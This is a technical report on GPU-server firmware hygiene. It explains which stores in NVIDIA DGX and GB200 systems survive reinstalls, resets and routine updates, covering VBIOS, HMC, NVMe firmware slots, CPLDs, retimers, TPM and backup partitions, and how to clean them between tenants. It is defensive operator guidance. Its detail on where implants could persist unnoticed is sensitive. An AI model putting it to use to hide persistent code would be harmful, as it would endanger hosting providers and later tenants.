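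AMD's accelerators store their firmware in much the same way. The board has a start-up image in its own flash, and the Linux driver, amdgpu, loads most of the remaining firmware from files on disk. A reinstall should therefore replace those files but leave the image in flash unchanged.

### What a GPU reset or power cycle clears

Resetting a GPU clears what is running on it but leaves the VBIOS and InfoROM stored on the board unchanged. The nvidia-smi reset command clears the GPU's hardware and software state, and the driver then has to load the GSP firmware again. On Ampere GPUs, start-up code also overwrites the GPU's memory to prepare its error correction, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. This should erase any code or data that exists only in GPU memory.

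The command isn't a dependable way to clean a GPU, though, because NVIDIA warns that a reset may not work in all cases and that some hardware on the board may not return to its initial state. If a GPU is unhealthy after a reset, NVIDIA recommends power cycling the whole server. That is also the safer choice for a server that may be compromised.

An ordinary power cycle leaves the server's BMC running. Restarting the BMC requires removing standby power, and even that clears only working memory. On a DGX B200, NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* tells technicians to unplug every power supply for five to six minutes. On a GB200 compute tray, an operator can do the equivalent remotely with a Redfish command.

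The nvidia-smi setting "persistence mode" keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU. It is unrelated to malware persistence and resets to off at every reboot.

### The HMC, FPGA and NVSwitches

The HMC, the GPU tray's management controller, has a writable file system and, on the GB200, an eMMC. A reinstall doesn't reach either, because the server's operating system can't address them as disks.

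NVIDIA provides commands for clearing both. They appear in the NVIDIA guide for the GB200 as a required step after anyone uses a debug token, a file that unlocks extra access for troubleshooting. The operator must remove the token, then do the following:

1. Reset the HMC's writable file system.
2. Erase the HMC's eMMC.
3. Erase the flash that holds the processors' variables, on both processor modules.
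4. Reset the BMC's writable file system.
5. Erase the BMC's eMMC.

This is also a useful model for cleaning between tenants, since it deals with several places that ordinary reprovisioning never touches. But it targets settings and stored data. It doesn't rewrite the main HMC or BMC firmware, and it doesn't include the VBIOS or the InfoROM.

A reinstall doesn't write to the tray's FPGA configuration either, or to the NVSwitch firmware in a DGX H100 or B200.

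### One package for the whole tray

A single NVIDIA package updates the GPU tray's firmware. An administrator sends it over the management network to the server's BMC and targets the whole tray. The BMC updates the VBIOS, NVSwitches, ERoTs, FPGA and other tray components in parallel. A power cycle activates the new versions.

On a DGX B200 with a VBIOS earlier than version 97.00.5E, updating directly to the latest version may fail because the two versions use incompatible data structures, so the operator has to install an intermediate package first.

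NVIDIA also tells operators to stop all GPU activity before the update. Even running nvidia-smi can prevent the VBIOS update, so a monitoring program that polls the GPUs every few seconds could leave just the VBIOS at its old version. Checking the version afterwards would reveal this if the new VBIOS has a different version number.

The GPU tray has to be on during the update. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article about servers with the HGX H100 assembly, explains that the BMC doesn't list the tray when the server is off, so the update fails its inventory check. For the GB200, NVIDIA also requires a running operating system for the VBIOS update. So the operator can't clean everything with the main processors off, even though that is the safer way to rewrite the BMC. If a server is suspect, the operator should boot a trusted temporary system for this step, not the tenant's old one.

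An update also may not install everything in its package. NVIDIA's GB200 guide includes the output of a dry run, which compares versions without installing anything. Of the 15 components the package covered in one compute tray, the tool would have updated seven (the HMC, two processors and four GPUs) and skipped eight (a CPLD, two FPGAs and five ERoTs) because their versions already matched. An altered FPGA image with an unchanged version number would have stayed in place. The B200 instructions mention a force_update option only for the server's own BMC.

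As on the DGX H100, the package has no new version for the GPUs' InfoROMs.

| Store | Location | Operating-system reinstall | GPU reset or power cycle | GPU tray package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | Memory on the GPU board | Unchanged | Unchanged | Updated if the version differs |
| InfoROM | Flash on the GPU board | Unchanged, though the driver may add records | Unchanged | Not replaced |
| GSP firmware | Server's disk, with a running copy on the GPU | Replaced | Running copy cleared, then reloaded from disk | Not included |
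| HMC firmware | GPU tray | Unchanged | Unchanged | Updated if the version differs |
| FPGA configuration | Probably a flash chip on the GPU tray | Unchanged | Unchanged | Updated if the version differs |
| NVSwitch firmware (DGX H100 and B200) | GPU tray | Unchanged | Unchanged | Updated if the version differs |

### NVLink switch trays

Reimaging a GB200 rack's compute trays leaves its nine switch trays as they were, and the compute trays' firmware packages don't update them either.

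Each switch tray runs NVOS from its own solid-state drive. One tray, typically the first, also runs the software that controls the rack's NVLink network. As on a DPU, an ordinary program that an intruder leaves on a tray's drive could survive a change of tenant.

Tenants normally have no login on NVSwitch trays, so these trays are less exposed than rented compute trays. But NVIDIA's GB200 guide publishes the default passwords for NVOS and the switch BMC, so an operator who doesn't change them relies entirely on the management network to keep intruders out.

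NVIDIA supplies the switch tray's firmware in three bundles, followed by a separate NVOS image. It recommends installing them in this order:

| Step | File | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BMC bundle | The BMC, the FPGA and ERoT firmware |
| 2 | CPLD bundle | All four CPLDs |
| 3 | BIOS bundle | The UEFI and ERoT firmware |
| 4 | NVOS image | The operating system and the NVSwitch chips' firmware |

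The operator also updates the compute trays in a set order, installing the BMC bundle first and the HMC bundle second, with a full power cycle after each. NVIDIA says the power cycle between bundles is needed because the BMC doesn't have enough memory to hold a second package until a restart clears the first.

The NVSwitch firmware works differently here than in a DGX H100. According to NVIDIA's *Upgrading System Firmware*, each NVOS release has a default version of the switch firmware, and NVOS tries to update the chips automatically when an operator installs a new release. An administrator can also supply a different firmware file and make it the new default, so anyone restoring a suspect switch tray should check whether its firmware source is "default" or "custom".

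Installing NVOS doesn't wipe the whole switch tray. It writes the new release to one of two partitions, and in NVIDIA's example the previous release remains in the other. NVIDIA says the password sometimes returns to its factory value after an installation, which suggests that it normally carries over. The three firmware bundles don't come with every NVOS release, so an operator who installs only what a release requires may go a long time without rewriting the BMC or the UEFI.

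The word "force" in NVOS commands can also mislead. When an operator installs an NVOS image, the option forces the reboot but doesn't guarantee that the install will rewrite firmware whose version already matches.

### What signature checks block

NVIDIA has changed how its GPUs check firmware, so evidence from one generation doesn't transfer neatly to the next.

On Ampere GPUs, a program in the VBIOS verifies other firmware after each reset and then loads it onto the GPU's small processors. That program runs in the GPU's most privileged mode and has its own RSA signatures. This first round of checks finishes before the Linux driver loads. The driver then takes part in a second round, which verifies and starts the GSP firmware.

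Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a dedicated security processor, the FSP. It starts as soon as the GPU has power and runs from permanent memory inside the chip, which nobody can rewrite. The FSP establishes the chain of trust before any other firmware may run. When the driver wants to start the GSP, the process is:

1. The driver waits for the FSP to finish its own secure boot.
2. It sends the FSP the location of the FMC, with a hash, a public key and a signature.
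3. The FSP verifies the FMC and starts it.
4. The FMC verifies the main GSP firmware and starts that.

In step 2, the driver supplies both the signature and the public key. If the FSP accepted any key, an attacker could sign altered code with their own key and pass the check. The FSP presumably also compares the key with a value it already trusts, although the kernel documentation doesn't describe that comparison.

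If these checks work as intended, an intruder with full control of the operating system can't simply edit a GSP file and have the GPU run it. Altered VBIOS code should also fail the checks. On the DGX H100, each GPU also has an ERoT outside the chip as a second check.

As with the UEFI and BMC, these checks don't remove altered code from the board, and they can't verify settings, which here means the contents of the InfoROM.

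### Evidence on GPU implants

People have altered VBIOS images for years, mostly for harmless reasons. Owners of consumer cards from NVIDIA's Kepler and Maxwell generations edited them to raise power limits, and the changes survived a reinstall because the image is stored on the board. NVIDIA stopped most of this by tightening its signature checks with the Pascal generation in 2016, although hobbyists released tools in 2023 that bypassed some of the restrictions on consumer cards. None of these modifications had to get past the extra protections of a DGX H100.

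Academic research has focused on what malicious GPU code could access. In *Understanding the Security of Discrete GPUs* (2017), Zhiting Zhu and colleagues altered the microcode on an NVIDIA GPU's internal processors and used it to access the computer's main memory. That access makes a GPU worth attacking, but the work doesn't show that the code would survive on a current GPU, where signature checks are an obstacle.

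GPUBreach, a more recent attack, targets GPU memory and a flaw in NVIDIA's driver. It can give an attacker control of the whole computer, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026). The researchers reported it to NVIDIA and three large cloud companies in November 2025. GPUBreach doesn't write to a firmware store, so a reinstall with a fixed driver should deal with the attack itself, but an intruder could still use control of the computer to try to alter firmware elsewhere in the server.

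The lack of a public case of a firmware implant on a data-centre GPU is somewhat reassuring, but probably less so than it would be for ordinary malware, because few operators inspect GPU firmware and an implant could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's security bulletins provide better evidence about current hardware. The most relevant flaws are in the HMC. In March 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that an administrator of the BMC on an eight-GPU Hopper system could also become an administrator of the HMC. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and lists running code and tampering with data among the possible results. In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw with the same description in the GB200, GB300 and B300, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025).

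Through these flaws, a tenant who broke into the motherboard's BMC could continue to the GPU tray's HMC, which has its own storage. Neither description includes replacing the HMC's signed firmware, so the flaws are evidence of access but not of a lasting implant. They are still a good reason to clean the BMC before the GPU tray, and to clean the HMC too whenever the BMC is suspect.

The known VBIOS flaws look less serious. A flaw in eight-GPU Hopper systems let a tenant with GPU access put the GPU into a bad state by writing to an unsupported register, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025). The stated result is denial of service, meaning the GPU may stop working.

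Another VBIOS flaw, from September 2025, could let an attacker set an unsafe debug access level. NVIDIA disclosed a matching flaw in the LS10, its Hopper-generation NVSwitch chip, which NIST's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025) describes in almost the same words. Debug access can sometimes get around normal protections, but NVIDIA again lists only denial of service as the result, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) gives the VBIOS flaw a score of just 4.2. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301*, the VBIOS flaw affects Hopper firmware up to version 1.7.1 and Blackwell firmware up to 1.2.0, with no known exploitation.

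Two disclosures from 2026 concern newer hardware. In March, NVIDIA fixed a flaw in a microcontroller for the B300's ConnectX-8 devices that could allow data tampering, according to VPN Central's *Critical NVIDIA flaws hit Apex, Triton, NeMo, and Megatron-LM*. In August, it disclosed a high-severity flaw in how NVOS configures its remote login service, SSH. Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA found this flaw itself. The July 2026 firmware for the DGX B200 also includes "security updates" for the GPU tray, but the highlights in NVIDIA's release notes don't explain them.

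The largest batch of flaws came on 30 September 2026, when NVIDIA disclosed 98 in its GPU display driver and rated 63 of them high severity. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that some are in firmware. If this is the firmware that comes with the driver, reinstalling from an up-to-date image fixes them. Reinstalling does not fix any of the VBIOS, HMC or NVSwitch flaws, which need the GPU tray package or, in a GB200 rack, the switch trays' own updates.

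## Does code in drives, CPLDs, retimers and power supplies survive?

Code in all of these parts survives an operating-system reinstall and a default cleaning cycle. A drive's firmware survives even erasing the entire drive. On a DGX, an operator has to install three separate NVIDIA firmware packages to cover the drives, CPLDs, retimers, PCIe switches, power supplies and TPM.

### What a disk wipe erases

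The drives in a GPU server normally use NVMe, a standard command set for solid-state drives. Its base specification (NVM Express, 2024) defines two commands for erasing a drive, Format NVM and Sanitize.

Format NVM changes how a drive lays out its data, such as its sector size. The administrator can add a secure erase, either a user data erase or a cryptographic erase. A user data erase removes everything the server has stored, including copies in the drive's cache and in blocks no longer in use. A cryptographic erase deletes the encryption key on a drive that encrypts data as it stores it, so nobody can read the data that remains. If all the data is encrypted, the drive may also carry out a user data erase by deleting the key.

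On some NVMe drives, a format erases only the namespace that the command specifies. Namespaces are divisions of a drive that administrators can create and the operating system treats as separate disks. Sanitize always covers the whole drive except any boot partitions, which hold start-up code, and any replay protected memory block, a small area for security data. According to AnandTech's *NVMe 1.3 Specification Published With New Features For Client And Enterprise SSDs*, sanitize can erase the flash blocks, overwrite them or destroy the key, though some drives don't support all three.

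| Command | What it erases | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Format NVM, no secure erase | Possibly the data in the selected namespaces | Firmware; other namespaces on some drives |
| Format NVM, user data erase | All user data in the selected namespaces | Firmware; other namespaces on some drives |
| Format NVM, cryptographic erase | The encryption key | Firmware; unreadable data; any unencrypted area |
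| Sanitize | User data on the whole drive | Firmware; boot partitions; the replay protected memory block |

Neither command replaces the drive's firmware, which has to carry out the erasure and accept the next command afterwards.

Erasing a drive from the UEFI erases no more of it than doing so from the operating system. QEMU's *NvmExpressMediaSanitize.c*, a UEFI driver copyrighted by Microsoft and Qualcomm, translates NIST's erasure methods into the same two commands.

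The newer NVMe 2.4 specification lets a server restore a drive to its factory-default configuration, according to Techstrong IT's *NVM Express Updates NVMe Standards for AI Virtualization and Security*. That sounds like a reset of settings, so it may not restore the factory firmware.

### Other code on a drive

Boot partitions, an optional feature of NVMe drives, let a computer read start-up code before it sets the drive up for normal use. NVM Express gives them their own update process, and an ordinary firmware update doesn't change them. Code in them can also survive a Sanitize command. This probably matters little on a DGX, which starts from UEFI code in the motherboard's flash, but an operator can check whether a drive has boot partitions and whether they are locked.

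Self-encrypting drives can have another such area, which holds a small program that prompts for a password before the drive unlocks. The server's main processors run this program at start-up. In the July 2025 draft of their NIST guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard give a sample vendor statement for an imaginary drive whose cryptographic erase leaves this area and the drive's logs in place. If Secure Boot is on, it should stop an altered program from running.

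### How a drive takes new firmware

An NVMe firmware update has three steps:

1. The server sends the image to the drive, in pieces if necessary.
2. It sends a Firmware Commit command, which tells the drive to check the image and store it in a firmware slot.
3. The drive starts running the new image at its next reset, or immediately if it supports that.

A drive can have up to seven firmware slots, and each commit writes to at most one. If the server doesn't specify a slot, the drive selects one. A commit can also activate an image already in a slot without writing a new one. If a new image fails to load, the drive goes back to the most recently activated slot, or to a permanent read-only image if it has one. An altered image could therefore stay in an unused slot through an update and run again later. To clean a suspect drive, an operator should write a trusted image to every writable slot.

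A tenant with administrator rights on a rented physical server can send these commands with nvme-cli, a standard Linux tool. According to nvme-cli's documentation, the *nvme fw commit* command lets the tenant choose the firmware slot and can also replace a boot partition.

The main obstacle is the drive's own check of the image, but the NVM Express standard requires very little of that check. Under the standard, an image is invalid if it has gaps or overlapping pieces, or if its beginning is missing. Any further checks are up to the manufacturer, who may use a checksum, a hash or a digital signature. Of these, only the signature reliably stops someone who writes their own firmware. Makers of data-centre drives commonly advertise signed firmware, but buyers should confirm it for each model. The manufacturer also decides whether a drive refuses older versions.

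NVIDIA supplies firmware for a DGX's drives in the component package, which is in the same download as the motherboard tray and GPU tray packages but is a separate file. According to NVIDIA's instructions for the DGX B200, the operator starts the server's operating system, uploads the component package to the BMC, waits for the update to finish and then reboots. This method requires BMC version 25.12.11 and UEFI version 1.7.8 or later. Installing only the two tray packages leaves the firmware on all ten drives in a DGX H100 unchanged.

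nvme-cli may be the better tool for forcing a rewrite of drive firmware. NVIDIA's instructions mention no force option for drives, whereas an NVMe commit replaces whatever is in the slot, and the standard does not require a version comparison. The operator should make sure the BMC isn't updating the same drive at the time, because NVM Express leaves the result of overlapping updates undefined. Altered drive firmware, like an altered BMC, could also report that it installed the new image without doing so.

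### What altered drive firmware could do

In February 2015, the security company Kaspersky reported that a group it called Equation had a tool for reprogramming the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands. The altered firmware survived reformatting the drive and reinstalling the operating system. Attackers have used this method in practice, although Kaspersky found very few victims.

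In 2013, Jonas Zaddach and colleagues built a firmware backdoor for a commodity hard drive that could change data as the computer wrote it and send stored data to a remote attacker. Neither case shows that a current data-centre drive would accept altered firmware.

If one did, the drive would be a good place for an intruder. An M.2 drive in a DGX supplies the next tenant's boot loader and operating system, and altered firmware could return bytes other than those the installer wrote. Secure Boot should catch a changed boot loader, but it doesn't check every file that loads later. Ironic's agent wouldn't catch the changed bytes, because it checks the image before installing it. NVMe drives also read and write the server's main memory directly, so altered firmware might be able to attack the running system unless the IOMMU restricts the drive.

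Altered drive firmware could also keep the previous tenant's data after a wipe and report that the erasure succeeded, since the drive itself reports the result.

### What NIST's guidelines cover

The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, doesn't mention firmware. This reflects the guidelines' purpose more than an oversight, because the draft defines sanitisation only in terms of access to data. The final version replaced the 2014 revision in September 2025, according to NIST's publication record, and NIST's announcement of it keeps the same definition.

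In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that people often wrongly expect a sanitised drive to resemble one fresh from the factory. They recommend asking the vendor which areas each sanitise command leaves out. The answer should include any boot partitions and pre-boot areas, and an operator could ask about firmware slots at the same time.

For most erasures, the draft accepts the tool's completion status and a check for errors as verification. Reading back samples of the drive is unnecessary unless the organisation requires it. This is reasonable for a healthy drive but gives little protection against one with altered firmware. Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge that users may be unable to tell how a drive performs an erasure.

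The draft also lists what a certificate of sanitisation should record, including the drive's model and serial number, the erasure method and the tool version, but the list omits the drive's firmware version. A provider can therefore follow the guidelines fully, hand over a correct certificate for every drive, and still return a server whose drives run altered code.

### Smaller parts on the boards

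Ironic's default cleaning leaves the smaller parts unchanged too, so on a DGX an operator needs NVIDIA's packages to rewrite them.

| Part | NVIDIA package that updates it on a DGX H100 | Could altered contents reach the server's memory? |
|---|---|---|
| CPLDs | Motherboard tray | Not directly |
| Retimers | Motherboard tray for two, GPU tray for eight | Uncertain, though they carry memory traffic |
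| PCIe switches | Motherboard tray for two, GPU tray for one | Plausibly |
| Power supplies | Motherboard tray | No documented route |
| TPM | Component package | No documented route |
| FRU data | Apparently none | Only through a flaw in software that reads it |

The last column is mostly inference, because nobody seems to have publicly reported an implant in any of these parts on a GPU server.

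According to NVIDIA, an administrator can update the DGX's components out-of-band over Redfish or with commands from the server's own operating system. In NVIDIA's instructions for the B200, sending the motherboard tray package with an empty list of targets makes the BMC update the UEFI, ERoTs, retimers, PCIe switches, power supplies and both CPLDs in one operation. The operation updates the BMC itself only if the operator uses the force option.

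This makes the BMC a route into nearly every small part on the motherboard. NVIDIA's release table and update instructions don't specify whether the CPLDs, retimers, switches and power supplies check signatures themselves. The BMC may check the package before passing on its contents, but that wouldn't help if an intruder controlled the BMC and could send an image directly to a chip.

### CPLDs

A CPLD sequences power and can control when other chips start. Its stored configuration describes a circuit, and most CPLDs have no processor to run a program. A CPLD also has no normal way to read or write the server's main memory.

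A CPLD can still affect security through the signals it controls. On some server boards, for example, it connects either the BMC or the main chipset to the UEFI flash, or controls the flash's write protection. An altered configuration might make the UEFI easier to change. It could also stop the server from starting, or hold a security chip in reset. How much of this applies to the DGX depends on NVIDIA's board design, which isn't public in that detail.

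In the closest published demonstration, Red Balloon Security showed in 2019 that an administrator of a Cisco router could alter the configuration of the FPGA that enforced secure boot. The FPGA loaded its configuration from an unprotected flash chip, so the change persisted and disabled the secure boot check at later starts. A CPLD's on-chip configuration is harder to reach with an external programmer, but someone who can use the normal update route doesn't need one.

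NVIDIA's motherboard tray package includes images for both the motherboard and midplane CPLDs. Writing these images is slow for such small chips, and a new image takes effect only after a full AC power cycle. An operator who only reboots the server may therefore leave the old configuration in use.

### Retimers

PCIe signals weaken as they cross a large board, so a retimer receives them and sends out a clean copy. The DGX H100 uses the same retimer, the Astera Labs PT5161L, on its motherboard tray and its GPU tray. Such retimers usually load their firmware from a small memory chip next to them. In NVIDIA's July 2026 release, the motherboard tray's two retimers have firmware version 2.07.19 and the GPU tray's eight have 2.7.20, so cleaning all ten requires both trays' firmware packages.

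All traffic between two devices linked through a retimer passes through it, but it is unclear whether altered firmware could read or change that traffic. At PCIe 5.0 speeds, dedicated circuits have to handle the data, and the firmware probably just sets up the link, adjusts the signal and monitors for errors. If so, altered firmware would most likely make the link slow, unreliable or dead. Changing a packet without detection would also require recalculating its error-checking code.

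Running an H100 in confidential computing mode gives a tenant some protection, because the mode encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU. A retimer on that path would carry only ciphertext.

No ERoT appears to protect the retimers on either tray, so altered code might run on them unless the PT5161L checks its own firmware.

### PCIe switches

Altered code in a PCIe switch would probably be more dangerous than in a retimer, because a switch routes each packet by its address and enforces rules about which devices may exchange data directly. The motherboard's two Broadcom switches have their own firmware, with version 0.0.7 for one position and 1.0.7 for the other, so an operator should compare each switch's firmware with the version for its position, not with the other switch's.

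A switch with altered firmware could copy traffic to the wrong device or loosen the rules on traffic between devices. It might also send memory requests that appear to come from another device. The IOMMU decides what memory a request may reach partly by which device sent it, so a forged identity could get a request past it. These attacks are inferred from what the switch does. How much control the firmware has over individual packets depends on the chip, and nobody seems to have demonstrated such an attack on this model.

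The two switches on the motherboard appear to have no ERoT, unlike the one in the GPU tray, so an operator needs to ask NVIDIA or Broadcom whether the switches verify their own firmware at start-up.

Some PCIe switches are built into other parts and have no row in the release table. For instance, NVIDIA's sample output for the DGX B200 includes a product description of the network cards that mentions a PCIe switch, which a network firmware update presumably covers. The same output lists a ConnectX-7 device that the update tool can't open. NVIDIA explains that this is an internal bridge device, not a card that connects the server to the cluster, and that operators update it through a separate process. An operator who updates only the network cards and ignores the expected error would leave the bridge unchanged.

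### Power supplies

A power supply's microcontrollers regulate its output, control its fans and report its condition to the BMC. NVIDIA's release table lists three firmware versions for the Delta model and one for the alternative LiteOn model. The LiteOn version may cover one controller or several. The BMC updates the supplies one at a time from the motherboard tray package.

Altered firmware could turn off a power supply, make it report false readings, or perhaps damage hardware with a bad voltage. Altering one supply may not stop the server, because a DGX H100 can keep running after losing one or two of its six. But an intruder who reached one through the BMC could probably reach the others the same way.

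Control over power can do more than cause an outage. Chen and Oswald's PMFault used a Supermicro server's management bus to change the processor's voltage. This caused errors in protected computations and, at higher voltages, could permanently damage the processor. The attack used the motherboard's voltage regulator, which feeds the processor directly. A power supply would have far less precise control because there are regulators between it and the processor.

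There is no documented route from a power supply to the server's main memory. The supply normally connects to the BMC over a slow management bus, and the BMC starts the exchanges. An altered supply could send replies designed to exploit a flaw in the BMC software that reads them, but no published work appears to show this on a GPU server.

This makes power supplies a poor place to hide code that steals data but a plausible place for sabotage. They are also easy to swap without opening the server, and a technician who moves one from a suspect machine to a healthy one moves its firmware with it.

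### The TPM

A TPM stores keys and boot measurements, and it also runs its own firmware. Some operators clear the TPM between tenants, which deletes the owner's keys but leaves the firmware unchanged.

On a DGX, the component package includes firmware for both the TPM and the drives. Before updating the TPM, the operator has to make sure it is enabled in the UEFI setup menu. NVIDIA's July 2026 table lists four current TPM versions, from 15.21 to 15.25, so two correctly updated servers may have different versions.

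A TPM answers commands and doesn't start transfers to main memory, so altered firmware would have no obvious way to take over the server. But it could quietly do serious harm by leaking keys, creating predictable ones or falsely reporting what the server started. In 2017, researchers found that a firmware bug had caused many Infineon TPMs to generate weak RSA keys. Owners had to update the firmware and then replace their keys, because the update didn't repair existing ones.

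TPMs are probably the best protected of the small parts. The update command in the TPM 2.0 standard requires the manufacturer's signature, although manufacturers may use a different update method.

### FRU data

FRU data aren't code and usually sit in a small EEPROM. They survive a reinstall, and NVIDIA's routine updates don't seem to rewrite them either. The release table lists a FRU version (0.7 for the H100 and 0.2 for the H200) but no update time, and NVIDIA's list of what the motherboard tray package updates on a B200 doesn't include FRU data.

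The BMC normally controls access to this memory. IPMI has a command for writing FRU data, so a tenant with administrator rights may be able to change this data if the server's local IPMI channel is open. Some boards write-protect the EEPROM, but NVIDIA's update documents don't specify whether the DGX does.

False FRU data can mislead the people and programs that rely on them, although the data can't run as code. If a provider tracks suspect machines by the serial number that the BMC reports, changing that number could let one return to service unnoticed. A malformed entry might also trigger a flaw in the BMC's software, though that is speculation for the DGX. An operator can detect a false serial number fairly easily by comparing what the BMC reports with the chassis label and purchase records.

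## Which copies does a firmware update leave unwritten?

A routine firmware update leaves most of a GPU server's firmware stores unwritten. The update tool skips components whose version already matches, a second copy may need a separate command, and some parts have their own update tools, which an operator can forget to run. New firmware may also not take effect until someone restarts the component or unplugs the server. A server's firmware can therefore be up to date even though the last update rewrote only four or five of its chips.

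NVIDIA's update procedure for the DGX B200 shows where each of these gaps comes from. The operator updates the BMC first, then the rest of the motherboard tray, then the GPU tray. Next, the operator updates the second copies, removes mains power, updates the network cards, and finally updates the TPM and drives.

### What happens when the version already matches

On a B200, the BMC installs an image only if it is newer than the installed version, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*. In another edition of the DGX update steps, NVIDIA says that the update skips components that already match the package's version. Under either rule, the tool does not rewrite a component that reports the current version number, whatever its flash contains.

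The one-command motherboard update skips the BMC unless the force option is on, so the full procedure updates the BMC in a separate step.

NVIDIA's sample inventory for the DGX H100 lists 54 components with code and marks 48 of them as up to date. For 30 of those 48, the installed version is newer than the packaged one, so "up to date" means only "not older than the packaged version". If the B200's rule also applies to the H100, installing those packages would skip all 48 and write only to the other six: the BMC, the HMC, the two motherboard ERoTs and the two motherboard PCIe switches.

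The comparison seems to involve only labels. NVIDIA's *GB200 NVL Update Examples* shows that the error message for a refused downgrade on rack-scale systems includes the term "component comparison stamp". This stamp is a number that the firmware's maker assigns to a release, not a hash of the code. NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72 Update Examples* shows the same message for a newer rack system.

### Two DGX H100 releases compared

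The July 2026 firmware release for the DGX H100 contains few new images. The table below compares its versions with those in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2*, the March release.

| Component | March 2026 (26.03.2) | July 2026 (26.07.2) |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | 26.03.03 | 26.06.24 |
| UEFI | 1.7.8 | 1.8.0 |
| Samsung PM9A3 M.2 drive | GDC7502Q | GDC7902Q |
| TPM | 15.21, 15.23 or 15.24 | 15.21, 15.23, 15.24 or 15.25 |
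| Both CPLDs, both motherboard ERoTs, power supplies, motherboard PCIe switches and retimers | – | No change |
| Intel network adapters and the other four drive models | – | No change |
| Everything on the GPU tray | – | No change |

The table in the July guide covers 66 components in one H100, excluding the optional network card. At most five have a newer image than in the March release: the BMC, the UEFI, the TPM and, if they are the Samsung model, two M.2 drives. An ordinary update would skip the other 61 on a server already at the March release.

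The two releases contain the same package file for the GPU tray. The number in its name, 251020, looks like a date in October 2025. NVIDIA's newest H100 update steps still use that file, alongside a motherboard package numbered 261111, so an operator could install every release for about a year without rewriting any VBIOS or NVSwitch firmware.

The B200 got the same motherboard changes over the same four months, but its GPU tray also got a new VBIOS and new firmware for the NVSwitches, ERoTs, HMC and FPGA. Only the tray's retimers stayed at the version in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1*. How much a routine update rewrites therefore depends on which chips NVIDIA had fixes for.

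The release tables list an update duration even for components that did not change, so a listed duration doesn't mean that an ordinary update writes that component. For example, NVIDIA gives a duration "from v26.03.2" for both CPLDs, although a server at that version already has the current CPLD images. These durations are useful for planning a forced rewrite.

### What the force option does

Setting ForceUpdate to true on the BMC overrides the version comparison. NVIDIA's update tool, nvfwupd, can enable, disable and check the setting, according to NVIDIA's *About the nvfwupd Tool*. The setting applies to the BMC, not to a single update, so it stays on until somebody turns it off. NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* ends with steps for disabling it and confirming the change. If an operator forgets them, a later update could install an old, vulnerable image by mistake.

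NVIDIA offers the forced-update option mainly for installing older versions. It should also work for rewriting the same version, but it is unclear whether it reaches every chip on the GPU tray. The Redfish guide describes it as applying to B200 system components in general, while the update steps mention it only for the BMC. An H100 owner can't avoid this uncertainty by forcing updates one GPU at a time, because the whole tray is a single update target, according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*.

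On the GB200 and Vera Rubin racks, the operator puts the force option in a parameters file that accompanies each update. This is safer in that nobody has to remember to turn the option off, but it also makes the option easier to omit. On the GB200, the default is to update all components without force.

From release 26.07.2 onward, an H100 can reinstall the retimer firmware from that release but can't install the retimer firmware from an earlier one, even though the version is the same in both. NVIDIA calls this a design limitation. One way to make sure an update actually writes the firmware is to install an older release and then return to the current one, but the first step would fail on the retimers.

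By contrast, the Redfish update command on NVIDIA's switch BMC ignores version checks and accepts any version, regardless of what the switch already has. But NVIDIA tells operators to use that command only for the BIOS, as a last resort, and to make all other updates through NVOS.

Forcing an update also can't write an image that the package doesn't contain, such as one for the InfoROMs.

### The second copies of the BMC and UEFI

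The BMC and the UEFI on a DGX each have two flash partitions, one for the active image and one for a backup. After installing new firmware and starting it successfully, the operator runs a separate command to copy it to the backup partition, which NVIDIA calls a background copy.

If the operator skips this command, the backup keeps the older version, along with any flaws the update fixed and any changes an intruder made to the backup. That code could run later if the active image failed and the component fell back to the backup.

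NVIDIA says a background copy on the B200 is necessary only when the two partitions differ, and that it will fail if their firmware versions are identical. Operators are supposed to check by reading both version numbers on the BMC's web dashboard. The instructions don't mention comparing the partitions' contents. As documented, then, a background copy can't replace an altered backup whose version number matches the active image's. The failure would also look normal, because NVIDIA tells operators to expect it.

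NVIDIA's *Background Copy for Targeted Components* gives clearer evidence of what the tool checks on the newer rack systems, because it includes a sample run on a BMC. The tool requests the copy, then reads the versions in the active and inactive slots every 20 seconds for up to ten minutes. In the sample, the inactive slot had no version for about seven minutes, then had the same version as the active slot, and the tool reported success. The blank period suggests that the BMC erased the old image before writing the new one, as an operator would want. But the tool reports success when the two version strings match, so if both slots had started with the same string, the first check might have passed before the BMC had copied anything.

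A background copy writes the contents of the active partition to the backup, so running it on a server with an altered active image would replace a clean backup with an altered one. An operator should rewrite the active image first.

The easiest time to rewrite both partitions is when a new version comes out. The update writes the new image, the versions then differ, and the background copy runs. Between releases, an operator could create the same conditions deliberately:

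1. Force an older trusted version onto the component and restart it.
2. Run the background copy, so that both partitions hold the older version.
3. Install the current version and restart the component again.
4. Run the background copy a second time.

NVIDIA doesn't document this as a cleaning procedure, but it follows from the version rule. It leaves the server running old firmware for a while, and rollback protection may block the first step. It also relies on the BMC, which may itself be suspect.

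The GPU tray's second copies require less work from the operator. According to NVIDIA's change log, BMC version 23.09.20 enabled background copying for ERoTs on the H100. In the update steps, the operator only confirms that the copy has finished by querying one ERoT, apparently the HMC's. An H100 tray has fifteen ERoTs, and a "Completed" status from one may not cover the rest, so querying each seems sensible. BlueField cards have another kind of second copy, the golden images, which need their own update.

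### Parts with their own update routes

The motherboard package can update 16 targets on a B200, from the BMC and UEFI to the power supplies and retimers. An operator has to update everything else by other routes. The H100 has the same motherboard targets and much the same other routes, except that a standard H100 has no BlueField cards.

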